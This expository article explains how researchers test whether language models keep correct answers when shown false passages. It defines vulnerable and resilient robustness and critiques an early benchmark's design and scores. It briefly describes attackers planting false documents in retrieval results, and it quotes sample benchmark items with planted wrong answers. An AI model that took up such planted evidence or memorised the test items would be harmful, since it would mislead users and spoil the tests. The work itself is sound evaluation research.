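# Measuring whether a language model is misled by false evidence: vulnerable and resilient factual robustness

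## How a model's memory and its prompt can disagree

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. When it answers a factual question, it can draw on two sources. The first is what it learned in training, which researchers call parametric knowledge, or the model's memory, because it is stored in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The second is the prompt, which is all the text the model receives when it answers, including the question and often a passage or web page. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) calls this second source contextual knowledge.

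A model's memory and its prompt often agree, or only one of them contains relevant information. When they contradict each other, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a minimal example, in which the sentence "The capital of France is London" comes before a question about the French capital. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two related kinds of conflict, one between different supplied passages and one within the memory itself, where a model gives different answers to different wordings of a question. Conflict within the memory makes it harder to study conflict between memory and prompt, because an answer that changes with the wording is hard to contradict.

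When a model's memory and its prompt disagree, either one can be wrong. Vulnerable robustness measures how well the model keeps a correct answer when the prompt contains false text, and resilient robustness measures how well it gives up a wrong answer when the prompt contains true text.

### Why the supplied text is often wrong

Most supplied text reaches a model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine or database picks out passages that seem relevant and the system adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A model's memory stops at the end of its training and goes out of date, as *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) notes, but retrieval can supply information about later events.

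But retrieval also brings in unreliable text. In May 2024, a search engine displayed advice to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, point out that both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, which were a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article. They also cite a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other.

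Most of this disagreement is innocent. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), annotators went through 458 queries with about nine search results each and marked 297 of them as conflicting. The reasons included pages that had gone out of date and honest differences of opinion. Only five cases were misinformation. (The researchers picked the queries by hand, so 297 in 458 is no estimate for the web at large.)

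Five is a small number, but it comes from ordinary searches in which nobody was trying to mislead anyone in particular. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) study attackers who write false documents designed to rank near the top of the results and end up in the prompt. When they gave models such documents alongside health questions, the answers got substantially worse, though less so when sound evidence was also included. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that pro-Kremlin outlets were mass-producing articles before generative AI became popular, and that generative AI has since raised the output of at least one site. The chatbots did well on NPR's 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results called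 for more caution, depending on the product. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got worse results from several models, which repeated false claims to its staff both before and after it had written about them.

Audits like these can detect that a chatbot has repeated a falsehood, but not where the falsehood came from, because nobody recorded how the model would have answered without the retrieved page.

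### The same question, asked twice

A test can show whether a page in the prompt changes a model's answer by asking the same question twice, once without the page and once with it. *Intuitive or Dependent?* (Ying, Cao and colleagues, 2023) builds a test of this kind from 11,684 existing questions.

SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, contains a Wikipedia passage that says the Normans gave their name to Normandy "in the 10th and 11th centuries", which is the correct answer to a question about the passage. Ying and colleagues had ChatGPT write three wrong answers in the same format, then picked one at random, here "8th and 9th centuries", as the planted answer. Next they had ChatGPT rewrite the passage so that everything about the correct answer fitted the planted one, with the rest unchanged. The rewritten passage places the Normans in the 8th and 9th centuries and moves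 the emergence of their identity from the first half of the 10th century to the first half of the 8th.

Most readers would not recognize this passage as a forgery, but one who knows some medieval history could, because the Normans' leader Rollo still swears fealty to Charles III of West Francia, who came to the throne in 898. Four human evaluators judged more than 95% of the rewritten passages in this part of the test to be highly misleading.

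The model now answers the question from its four options, without a passage. This is its closed-book answer. If it is correct, the question goes into the model's known set, and otherwise into its unknown set. The sets differ between models. On the SQuAD questions, ChatGPT got 65.3% right closed-book, while Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, got 32.3%. The experimenter then gives the model a question from its known set again, this time with the false passage in the prompt, and records its response.

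*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), the newest test of this design, sorts responses into four types: Stick (the correct answer), Follow (the answer planted in the false passage), Wrong (some other wrong answer) and Reject (the model declines to answer). One question asks whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The correct answer is Xavier Becerra, but the false passage supports Julian Castro. OpenAI's o4-mini answered Becerra without a passage. With the false passage, it still answered Becerra when the prompt invited it to use its own knowledge as well, but switched to Castro when the prompt told it to check the passage and treat it as the primary source. A score from such a test therefore always depends on both the model and the prompt.

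Keeping the four outcomes separate can change how a result is interpreted. Pham and Tran gave Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, false facts along with questions that it could answer correctly on its own. It answered correctly about 12% of the time, gave a wrong answer 20% of the time, and declined to answer in the remaining two thirds or so of cases. Counting only whether the model was still correct would have grouped those refusals with the wrong answers, making the model look more easily misled than it was. Refusals also affect results outside the laboratory. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, and attributes the gap mainly to how often the Chinese chatbots decline to respond.

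### What a good answerer does

Memory can be right or wrong about a question, and so can the context, the text placed in the prompt. That gives four cells.

| | Context right | Context wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | Give the answer both sources support | Keep the remembered answer |
| **Memory wrong** | Take the answer from the context | Decline to answer |

The two cells where exactly one source is right are the most interesting, and a model can fail differently in each. *HealthContradict* (2025), a medical version of the test, defines "vulnerability to misleading context" as a correct answer that becomes incorrect after the model reads wrong text, and "over-reliance on parametric knowledge" as an incorrect answer that stays incorrect after the model reads correct text.

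When neither the model's memory nor its prompt has the right answer, the model should decline to answer, but this is hard to do. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, trained models to do it. They preferred "I don't know" even to the correct answer, on the grounds that rewarding a correct answer with no support encourages speculation. With an early open model, LLaMA-2-7B, and ordinary retrieved passages, 1,241 of 3,610 questions from a standard collection fell into this category. Those passages merely lack the answer, and a passage that argues for a false answer is a harder test. On events from before the models' training ended, the five models Lai and Huang tested gave the planted answer to between 54% and 94% of the questions they could not answer alone, compared with 22% to 74% of those they could. Having the right answer in memory helps, but in most of these models it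 did not help enough. All five are well behind the best models of late 2026.

The experimenter knows the correct answer, but the model cannot look it up. It has only a remembered answer and a passage that contradicts it, whichever of the two is right. The strength of the disagreement does not indicate which is correct either, as Pham and Tran show for a common measure of it. The model has to use something else to choose between them, such as how reliable the passages in this setting usually are, or how confident it is in its own answer.

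### Guesses and samples

These tests often use multiple-choice questions because a program can score them by comparing the model's choice with the answer key. However, a model that hasn't learned the answer can still pick it by chance. If the model is equally likely to pick any of *k* options, it is right with probability 1/*k*, which is 25% for four options.

This guessing rate distorts both halves of the test. Vicuna-13B answered 32.3% of the SQuAD questions correctly. If it knew the answer to a share *p* of them and guessed evenly among four options on the rest, then *p* + (1 − *p*)/4 = 0.323, which makes *p* about 0.10. About seven in ten of the questions in its known set would then be lucky guesses. In the second half, a model that ignored the passage and guessed again would choose the correct answer 25% of the time, one of the two other wrong answers 50% of the time, and the planted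 answer 25% of the time, which would look like successful deception.

Real models don't guess evenly, so the arithmetic is only a guide. On MuSiQue, a collection of questions that take several steps to answer, Vicuna-13B scored 17.7% closed-book, which is below the guessing rate. Plausible wrong options and refusals can both lower a score this far.

Lai and Huang avoid the problem by letting models answer in their own words, since a blind guess at the name of a cabinet nominee is rarely correct. But free-form answers require judgments such as whether "Lt. Gov. of Virginia" counts as "Lieutenant Governor". They used a language model to make these judgments and a second model to check 200 of its labels. The two agreed on 92%. Of the 50 answers that the first model had labelled as wrong but different from the planted answer, the second labelled seven as correct and three as the planted answer.

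A model assigns a probability to every possible next word or, put more simply, to every answer option. The experimenter can either sample, which means drawing an answer at random according to those probabilities, or always take the most likely one. The second method is called greedy decoding, or "temperature 0" after the setting that produces it, and both Ying and colleagues and Lai and Huang use it.

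Suppose that a model, with no passage in the prompt, assigns a probability of 40% to the correct centuries for the Normans, 35% to the 8th and 9th centuries, and 15% and 10% to the two other options. Greedy decoding returns the correct answer, so the question goes into the known set as if the model were sure of it, although sampling returns that answer only 40% of the time. If the model is sampled twice with no passage added, 35% of the second answers that follow a correct first answer will be the 8th and 9th centuries. An experimenter who had added a false passage before the second sample might attribute all of these changes to the passage.

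Greedy decoding removes that element of chance but hides how close the options' probabilities were. Suppose a model gives the correct option 40% and the planted one 35%. A passage that moves three points from the first to the second leaves them at 37% and 38%, and the recorded answer flips. It would also flip if the passage moved all 40 points. For this reason, some researchers ask more than once before they credit a model with an answer. Sun and colleagues draw several samples and require a minimum share of correct ones, Pham and Tran combine one greedy run with five sampled runs, and *Task Matters* (2025) requires the same greedy answer under every wording of the prompt.

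### One answer, several possible causes

Suppose a model answers "10th and 11th centuries" closed-book and "8th and 9th centuries" after reading the false passage. The obvious explanation is that it gave the passage's claim more weight than its memory. This is what most people mean when they call a model misled.

The model may also have guessed both times and been right only the first time. Or it may have favored the right answer only slightly, like the 40-to-35 model above, so that almost any change to the prompt, even an added paragraph on an unrelated subject, could have changed its answer.

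The model may instead have copied the false answer from its prompt. Language models readily continue patterns that have already occurred in their input, and *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses this tendency deliberately. Its prompts state something false, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then begin the same sentence again for the model to finish. *Context Copying Modulation* counts "Italy" as following the context, but the model could have produced it by repeating the word that came after "capital of" last time, without weighing any claim about Paris. Similarly, the false Norman passage contains the phrase "8th and 9th centuries" shortly before the model has to choose among four options, one of which is the same phrase.

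In the experimenter's records all of these look identical: a question from the known set, a false passage, the planted answer.

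## Vulnerable and resilient robustness: definitions and first results

Ying and colleagues reduce records like these to two percentages, which they named vulnerable robustness (VR) and resilient robustness (RR). The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still build tests this way, and some small decisions in the original design substantially affect what the scores mean.

### The two formulas

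Let D⁺ be a model's known set and D⁻ its unknown set. For a question x, let a be the correct answer, c⁻ a misleading context and c⁺ a correct one. Let f(x, c) be the option the model picks when it reads x together with the context c. The notation 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and |D⁺| is the number of questions in D⁺. Then

VR = (1/|D⁺|) · Σ 1[f(x, c⁻) = a], summed over every x in D⁺

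RR = (1/|D⁻|) · Σ 1[f(x, c⁺) = a], summed over every x in D⁻

VR is the share of questions the model answered correctly closed-book that it still answers correctly when asked again with a passage supporting a wrong answer. RR is the share of all the other questions that it answers correctly when asked again with a passage supporting the correct answer. If a model answers 200 questions correctly closed-book and still answers 90 of them correctly after reading false passages, its VR is 90/200, or 45%.

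Only correct answers score, so the planted answer, any other wrong option and a refusal all count as zero. Ying and colleagues interpret a VR near zero as reliance on the false passage and an RR near zero as reliance on memory. This is often right, but a model that refused every question would also score zero on both while relying on neither. A model that always picked the option the passage supports would have an RR of 100% and a VR of 0%, so a high RR alone doesn't show good judgment. The two scores only make sense together, and the paper averages them into one number, factual robustness (FR).

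### Two confusing names

A higher vulnerable robustness (VR) score means a model is harder to mislead, although the name sounds like a measure of vulnerability. GPT-4, which scored 50, was harder to mislead than LLaMA-13B, which scored 20.

The term "resilient" can also confuse readers, because later researchers use it for what VR measures. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou et al., 2026) defines "epistemic resilience" as keeping a correct medical judgment when someone adds plausible but false context. Across 11 configurations of recent models, a single false sentence in favor of one wrong option turned an average of 51.5% of initially correct answers into incorrect ones, which corresponds to a VR of 48.5%. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort kept about 64% of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort kept only 35%, although it had done slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the original questions.

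*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) puts a model under pressure over several turns of a clinical conversation. Its "belief resilience score" depends on how late the model abandons an initially correct answer. Despite its name, the score is like VR in the older paper, not RR, because it measures whether a model keeps a correct answer.

### Where the questions come from

The 11,684 questions come from four existing collections. SQuAD and MuSiQue test factual knowledge from Wikipedia passages, while ECQA and e-CARE test common sense.

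| Collection | Questions | Options per question | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 5,924 | 4 | Rewritten passage |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 4 | Rewritten passage |
| e-CARE | 2,122 | 2 | Invented explanation |
| ECQA | 1,221 | 5 | Invented explanation |

For the reading questions, ChatGPT wrote both the wrong options and the misleading passages, as in the Normans example. Four human evaluators looked at 100 sets of options without a passage, and in 98% of cases they could not tell which option was correct. A model would therefore have had trouble spotting the invented options by their form alone.

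But an option that looks as good as the right answer may also be correct. One question is which war in Ireland featured Huguenot regiments. The answer key has "Williamite war", but one of the supposedly wrong options, "Jacobite War", is another name for the same war. ChatGPT chose "Jacobite War" closed-book and got no credit, so the question went into its unknown set. After reading a passage that contained the words "Williamite war", it switched to that answer, which counted as a successful correction.

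The rewriting can also fail to make a passage misleading. Another question is how many people work at the university connected with Mark F. Green, and the correct answer is 11,900. The passage meant to mislead the model still lists the University of Oklahoma, where Green studied, with 11,900 employees. Vicuna-13B answered correctly closed-book but answered 8,200 when given this passage. This lowers its VR even though 8,200 appears nowhere in the passage.

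Ying and colleagues present both cases as illustrations, which can't show how common such slips are. Human evaluators read 100 of the misleading texts from each collection and found more than 98% of them at least somewhat misleading, which suggests that most of the texts worked as intended.

The commonsense questions had no passage in which to swap a name or a date, so the researchers used a different method. They picked one of each question's wrong options (e-CARE questions have only one) and asked ChatGPT for a short explanation of why it might be right. For a question about where one is likely to find a hamburger, with "pizza" as the wrong answer, ChatGPT wrote, "Pizza places often also serve hamburgers on their menu."

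This is true enough, and so is much of the explanation that changed Bard's answer to a question about why someone with a lot on their mind might keep waking up at night. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, first answered "depression", then read that happiness can cause excitement and overthinking, and answered "happiness". The second answer was wrong according to the key, but it's a stretch to say that false evidence misled Bard. In this part of the dataset, VR is closer to a measure of whether a model abandons the most likely answer when given a reason for a less likely one. The human evaluators seem to have noticed the difference, since they judged more than 65% of the commonsense explanations to be highly misleading, compared with 95% of the rewritten passages.

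### Twenty-four instructions

A score depends on the prompt as well as the model, so the researchers assembled a pool of 24 instructions. Four people wrote drafts, and three language models rephrased them. Twelve of the instructions don't specify how the model should treat the context. The other twelve include what the paper calls a hint, usually a warning that the context may contradict the real world and an instruction to the model to judge for itself.

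Four of the pool's twelve instructions with a hint direct the model back to the context when it conflicts with the model's beliefs, which is nearly the opposite of a warning. Two of these four are identical except for a typo.

The closed-book question came with a much shorter instruction, which simply asks the model to help answer it. The 24 longer instructions all allow the model to reply "None" if it can't determine the answer. The run with a false passage therefore adds both the passage and explicit permission to decline. A model that was unsure all along might pick an option in the closed-book run and say "None" in the other, and VR would count the loss as an effect of the passage. Temperature 0 removes random variation between the runs but not this difference in instructions.

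For each model, the researchers tried the instructions on a small sample of questions, then ran the main test with the one that gave the highest robustness. This is a reasonable way to keep a badly worded prompt from ruining a model's score, but it affects the comparison between models.

On prompts with worked examples, ChatGPT's selection scores ranged from 59% to 64% across the twelve instructions without a hint, while Vicuna-13B's ranged from 40% to 61%. ChatGPT leads by 3 points when each model gets its best instruction, but by 11 points, 61% to 50%, when the scores are averaged over all twelve. Choosing the best instruction favors a model whose answers depend heavily on wording, because it leaves out the prompts on which the model did badly. Someone who writes one prompt without testing others should probably expect a score nearer the average.

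Each model's best instruction is the one that gives the highest combined robustness, which also complicates comparing models on VR alone. One model may get an instruction that helps it resist false passages, while another gets one that helps it use true passages. Part of the difference between their VR scores would then come from the instructions.

### The first scores

Ying and colleagues ran ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B on the whole dataset and, to save computing time, ran five more models on a smaller subset. These are the results in percent, though as a ranking of models they are only of historical interest.

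| Model | VR | RR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 | 88 |
| Bard | 54 | 68 |
| Claude | 34 | 57 |
| ChatGPT | 32 | 79 |
| Vicuna-13B | 25 | 48 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 24 | 62 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 21 |

GPT-4 lost half of the answers it had known when it was shown a passage that contradicted them, and only Bard lost a smaller share. When given a correct passage, GPT-4 correctly answered 88% of the questions it had not known. This is its RR, but a table in the paper's appendix gives 81%. The two tables also give different averages of VR and RR for GPT-4, 69 and 66. Each average is consistent with the RR in its own table, so the averages don't show which RR is right. GPT-4 has the highest RR either way, but its lead over ChatGPT is nine points with the first figure and two with the second.

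LLaMA-13B answered about 20% of questions correctly with false passages and about the same share with true ones. Random guessing would get about 29% right over the whole dataset, given the number of options in each collection. LLaMA-13B was the only model tested without instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, and much of its low score may reflect trouble with the task itself. Its VR of 20 is therefore weak evidence that false passages were especially persuasive to it.

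RR is higher than VR in every row, though only by a point for LLaMA-13B. The paper concludes that models are worse at resisting false prompts than at using correct ones, and that VR should be improved. The scores fit the first claim, but a general tendency to follow the prompt raises RR and lowers VR at the same time, so the gap doesn't show that models have one skill and lack the other. It may mostly reflect how strongly they follow the prompt.

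The two columns also come from different questions, since VR uses what a model knows and RR uses what it doesn't. And the sets differ from row to row. A model that knows more will have harder questions in its known set, perhaps with answers that it holds less firmly. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, who ran a similar test on fifteen newer systems, point out that a fair ranking needs questions that the compared models have in common, as well as a record of how many each could answer on its own. (Lucky guesses in the known set are a separate problem.)

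### Facts and common sense

ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B did better on the commonsense questions than on the factual ones when they had no passage, but were more robust on the factual questions when given passages. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend using retrieval to fill gaps in a model's factual knowledge but improving its common sense in training, since text in the prompt is a less reliable way to supply it.

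Comparisons between the two halves of the dataset call for caution because the halves differ in more than subject matter. Each factual question comes with a Wikipedia paragraph in which one detail has been changed, while each commonsense question comes with a sentence or two of reasoning. The factual questions have four options, but e-CARE questions have only two. With two options, a model is more likely to get the correct closed-book answer by chance, and every wrong choice is also the planted answer.

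It is still striking that the models did worse on the texts that people found less misleading. One possible reason is that commonsense questions ask for the most likely answer, and a new consideration can change what seems most likely without contradicting anything the model knows. By contrast, the claim that the Normans named Normandy in the 8th century can be true only if something the model learned in training is wrong. If so, the difference in results has less to do with the kind of knowledge than with whether the text contradicts what the model knows. Someone could test this by writing flatly false explanations for the commonsense questions and seeing whether VR goes up.

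### Correcting a belief or filling a gap

RR has an ambiguity that VR lacks, because the unknown set includes both wrong answers and invalid ones such as "None". Ying and colleagues openly accept this, describing RR as the use of correct information when memory is "insufficient or flawed".

Filling a gap in knowledge and correcting a mistake are different abilities. A model that hasn't learned when a company was founded only has to find the date in the passage, while a model that has learned a wrong date has to give it up. Memory and prompt conflict only in the second case. A model that fills gaps well but often fails to correct its mistakes could still have a high RR if most of its unknown set consists of gaps.

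Counting a closed-book answer of "None" as a gap and a wrong option as a false belief doesn't separate the two very well in this test. The closed-book instruction doesn't offer "None", so a model with no idea is likely to pick an option anyway. For instance, ChatGPT answered closed-book that the group to which European Movement Germany belongs has the goal of "economic deregulation", then changed its answer after reading a passage that gives the goal as European integration. It may have really associated the group with deregulation, or it may have guessed badly among the four options. The first would be a correction and the second would be closer to looking something up, but RR adds one to the total in both cases.

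### Worked examples in the prompt

The prompts described so far contain only an instruction, a passage and a question. Researchers often put a few solved examples in front, a method called few-shot prompting, because models tend to imitate them. Ying and colleagues added three examples, each with its own passage, question and answer, and varied whether the answers were right. In the all-positive condition, all three answers are correct. In the VR test, the prompt then contains three misleading passages, each followed by the correct answer, demonstrating how to resist such passages. In the all-negative condition, all three answers are wrong, and in the mixed condition some are right and some are wrong.

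As expected, ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B had their highest VR and RR with all-positive examples. Surprisingly, even these didn't consistently beat using no examples. Of the two models, only Vicuna did notably badly with mixed examples.

The paper suggests two reasons why good examples help so little. The model may copy the form of their answers and ignore the reasoning, or the longer prompt may interfere. A case in the appendix fits the first reason. The example in the prompt concerns a student who is about to choose a branch of systematics, and its answer draws a nonsensical conclusion from a remark about colleges. ChatGPT then reads that training hard in weightlifting often involves learning new skills, and answers that new skills are the more likely result of hard training, although closed-book it had said that the muscles grow. This repeats the example's mistake quite closely, but it's hard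 to know how much the example contributed without a run on the same question with the example removed.

The paper's overall few-shot scores average the three conditions, so they include prompts that demonstrate the error VR is supposed to detect. A lower few-shot score therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence against examples in general.

### What a warning does

The obvious way to keep a false passage from misleading a model is to tell the model that the passage may be false. Ying and colleagues measured the effect of this warning.

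| | Planted answers | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no warning | 3,902 | 637 |
| ChatGPT, warning | 3,638 | 892 |
| Vicuna-13B, no warning | 2,496 | 267 |
| Vicuna-13B, warning | 2,216 | 1,035 |

The planted answers come from the VR run, so the right denominator for their count is the size of the known set. Multiplying each collection's size by the share ChatGPT answered correctly closed-book, and summing, gives about 7,340 known questions. ChatGPT therefore gave the planted answer on about 53% of the questions it had known, and on about 50% when warned.

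Invalid answers rose from 637 to 892 of the 11,684 responses in the VR and RR runs combined, or from 5.5% to 7.6%. This increase of 255 nearly equals the decrease of 264 in planted answers. The remaining responses, which were either correct or wrong in some other way, increased by nine in total.

That doesn't prove that the same 260 or so questions changed from planted answers to invalid ones, since some of the new invalid answers may come from the RR run, where the passage was correct and declining was a mistake. But it suggests that the warning rarely had the hoped-for effect of making the model answer from memory, and the paper concludes that detailed instructions "are not magic". The tradeoff was much worse for Vicuna, which gave 280 fewer planted answers but 768 more invalid ones, so it also gave 488 fewer responses of other kinds.

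Whether this makes the warning useless depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. Someone asking about a drug dose is better off with no answer than with a false one, so for them even ChatGPT's small shift is an improvement. VR doesn't reflect this improvement because a refusal and a planted answer both score zero.

Newer experiments show much the same trade-off. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, gave six open models questions with "Insufficient information" as one of the options. Some contexts were false, and others were true but didn't apply to the question, such as California's minimum wage for a different year. On questions the models could answer without context, they gave the planted answer 75.4% of the time when the context was false and 29.3% when it was true but didn't apply. Telling the models to use only context that applies to the question, and to abstain otherwise,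 roughly halved the second figure, mainly because they abstained far more often. It also lowered accuracy when the correct context was present.

When a model abstains, it avoids giving a wrong answer, but the option to abstain does little for the questions it still answers. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models answered 2,350 times instead of abstaining when given a misleading passage. They gave the planted answer in 59.6% of these cases, another wrong answer in 36.2%, and the correct one in 4.3%.

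### Telling the model which source to trust

Ying and colleagues also tried assigning the model a role that, unlike a warning, specifies whether it should trust the context. In the "intuitive" role, the model is an all-knowing expert who must not believe any word of the context. In the "dependent" role, it is an unschooled child who knows virtually nothing and must answer from the context alone.

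As expected, each model had its highest VR as the expert and its highest RR as the child. GPT-4 changed most. Its scores in the two roles differed by 0.8, compared with 0.45 for ChatGPT and 0.15 for LLaMA-13B, on the paper's decision-making style score, which runs from −1 (always following the prompt) to +1 (always following memory). Each role combines a character with an explicit order about the context, so it is hard to tell which caused the change. The expert's instructions also require the model to choose an option, which the ordinary ones don't, and this alone could raise VR by turning some refusals into correct answers.

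The paper then computes an "upper bound" for each model by averaging its VR as the expert and its RR as the child. This is 80% for GPT-4, 74% for Bard and 63% for ChatGPT. GPT-4's two scores therefore add up to 160%. Its RR as the child can't be above 100%, and it can't be below GPT-4's ordinary RR of 81% or 88%, because the child role gave the highest RR. So its VR as the expert is between 60% and 79%. The same calculation puts ChatGPT's VR as the expert at 47% at most.

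A model that ignored the context would keep all its known answers, except perhaps a few lost because the instruction changed. When told not to believe any of the context, GPT-4 lost at least a fifth of its known answers and ChatGPT lost more than half. Either the context influenced these models despite the instruction, or many of the answers were so unstable that a new prompt was enough to change them.

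Current systems are harder to mislead, but their instructions still affect how often they are misled. *RAG-Stress* compares a strict instruction, to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even when they appear mistaken, with a soft one that lets the model's own knowledge override them. On one of its three main question sets, GPT-5.6 gave the planted answer to about 20% of the questions it knew under the strict instruction and 8% under the soft one. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the rates were 38% and 26%. The strict instruction produced more planted answers in all fifteen systems, and the average gap ranged from 10.9 to 13.5 points across the three question sets.

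Rewording the two instructions without changing their meaning made little difference to the gap. With two alternative versions of each instruction, it stayed between 10.8 and 11.6 points for one model and between 7.8 and 9.3 for another. Vicuna's spread in 2023 was much larger, at 21 points. But the older instructions differed in more than wording (some asked for a reason, for example), so the comparison can't show that newer models are less sensitive to wording.

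The two papers differ on whether trusting the context helps. Ying and colleagues found that the dependent role raised RR. In a separate check on 500 questions with two small models, *RAG-Stress* found that the strict instruction increased planted answers by 14.0 and 9.7 points but brought no clear gain on the questions that the models had failed closed-book, even with a correct document. The results probably differ because each paper compared against a different instruction. Ying and colleagues compared the dependent role with one that told the model to disbelieve the context. A model told this can hardly learn from the context, so almost any other instruction would look better. *RAG-Stress* compared the strict instruction with a soft one that already lets a model use the document when it has nothing better, so being stricter mostly adds harm.

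This also makes the "upper bound" of 80% hard to achieve in practice, because someone has to assign GPT-4 the expert's role whenever the passage is false and the child's role whenever it is true. Anyone who can reliably tell which passages are false could leave them out of the prompt instead.

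## Combining the two scores into one

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou point out that a model that ignored every passage would excel at a test containing only false passages, so they test with correct passages too. The same problem comes up in training. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only to resist wrong answers became bad at accepting right ones, and models trained only to accept had the opposite problem.

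Ying and colleagues combine the two scores in two ways. Factual robustness (FR) measures how well a model finds the right answer, and the decision-making style score (DMSS) measures which source it relies on more, whether or not that source is right.

### The average

FR = (VR + RR) / 2

LLaMA-2-13B-chat has a VR of 24 and an RR of 62, so its FR, the average of the two, should be 43, but the paper prints 39 in two tables. Rounding can't explain a difference of four points, so at least one of the three printed numbers is wrong. The model ranks fifth of seven with either FR.

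*ClashEval* reports much the same score under the name "accuracy". Wu and colleagues gave models 1,294 questions on six subjects, with documents in which the answer was either correct or altered. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model of the time, gave the correct answer in 58.5% of cases when only its memory was right and in 90.1% when only the document was right. Its accuracy is the average of the two, 74.3%.

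Weighting VR and RR equally keeps a model from scoring higher just because it knows less. If all the answers were pooled instead, the score would rise as a model knew less, because most models have a higher RR than VR. ChatGPT, with a VR of 32 and an RR of 79, knew about 63% of the questions in Ying and colleagues' dataset, so its pooled score would be 49%. If it had known only 37%, like Vicuna-13B, the same VR and RR would give it a pooled score of 62%. Its FR would be about 56% in both cases.

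### The difference

DMSS is the share of answers that match the model's memory minus the share that match the prompt. On a known question with a false passage, the correct answer matches memory and the planted answer matches the prompt. On an unknown question with a true passage, the closed-book answer matches memory and the correct answer matches the prompt. All other answers count as zero.

Let p be the share of all questions that are in the model's known set. Let N be the rate at which the model gives the planted answer on known questions, and S the rate at which it repeats its own wrong answer on unknown ones. Then

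DMSS = p(VR − N) + (1 − p)(S − RR)

Imaginary models are a good way to check what this formula measures. The ones below answer questions with four options.

| Imaginary model | VR | N | S | RR | FR | DMSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always follows the prompt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Always follows memory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 |
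| Tosses a coin between prompt and memory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Judges the evidence perfectly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2p − 1 |
| Always picks the wrong source | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 2p |

For models that can't distinguish good evidence from bad, DMSS measures the preference between prompt and memory, as intended, and FR doesn't depend on that preference. If such a model follows the prompt with a fixed probability q and its memory otherwise, its DMSS is 1 − 2q and its FR is 0.5 for every q.

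The combined score can misrepresent a model that always picks the right source. If the model can answer a share p of the questions correctly from memory, it follows its memory on those and the prompt on the rest, so it scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is 0 only when p = 0.5. At p = 0.8 the model scores +0.6, which looks like a bias toward its memory, and at p = 0.2 it scores −0.6, which looks like a bias toward the prompt, though it has no bias in either case. At p = 0.5, a model that always picks the wrong source also scores 0.

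### The reported styles

Ying and colleagues take the names of three styles from research on how people make decisions, including how college students choose careers. A model that scores near +1 is "intuitive", one near −1 is "dependent", and one near 0 is "rational".

| Model | FR (%) | DMSS | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69 | −0.10 | Rational |
| Bard | 61 | −0.01 | Rational |
| ChatGPT | 56 | −0.43 | Dependent |
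| Claude | 45 | −0.43 | Dependent |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 39 | −0.46 | Dependent |
| Vicuna-13B | 36 | −0.31 | Dependent |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | +0.39 | Intuitive |

The paper suggests that instruction tuning makes models dependent, and that GPT-4 and Bard are rational because very large models both remember more and follow instructions better. But remembering more could raise DMSS by itself. ChatGPT gave the planted answer on about 53% of its known questions, which fits its reported DMSS only if S was close to zero. If both rates stayed the same but ChatGPT knew 90% of the questions instead of 63%, its DMSS would rise from −0.43 to −0.27. Some of the gap between the "dependent" and "rational" models may therefore come from how much they know.

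LLaMA-13B's DMSS of +0.39 is the strangest. The paper labels the model rational in its text but intuitive in its table, and only "intuitive" fits that score. With a VR of 20%, the known questions can add at most 0.20 × p to the DMSS, even if the model never gave a planted answer. The rest has to come from the unknown questions, and with an RR of 21%, the score can reach +0.39 only if S is at least about 60%. So LLaMA-13B kept one in five of its right answers but repeated at least about three in five of its wrong ones, whereas a model that relied on its memory would have kept right and wrong answers alike.

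A more likely explanation is that LLaMA-13B, which had no instruction tuning, often failed to give a valid answer. The unknown set includes such failures, and the formula only checks whether the two responses match. If the researchers' program applied the formula literally, two "None" responses in a row counted as relying on memory.

A fixed habit can also look like trust in memory. A model that picked option A every time would score +1.

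### What a good judge should score

Since a perfect judge scores 2p − 1, the target differs from model to model. A perfect judge with ChatGPT's knowledge would score +0.26, and one with Vicuna's knowledge would score −0.26. Vicuna's own score was −0.31, which is almost the same as that of a flawless judge who knew as much as Vicuna did. (The shares of known questions come from the whole dataset and the reported DMSS from a subset, so the match is approximate.)

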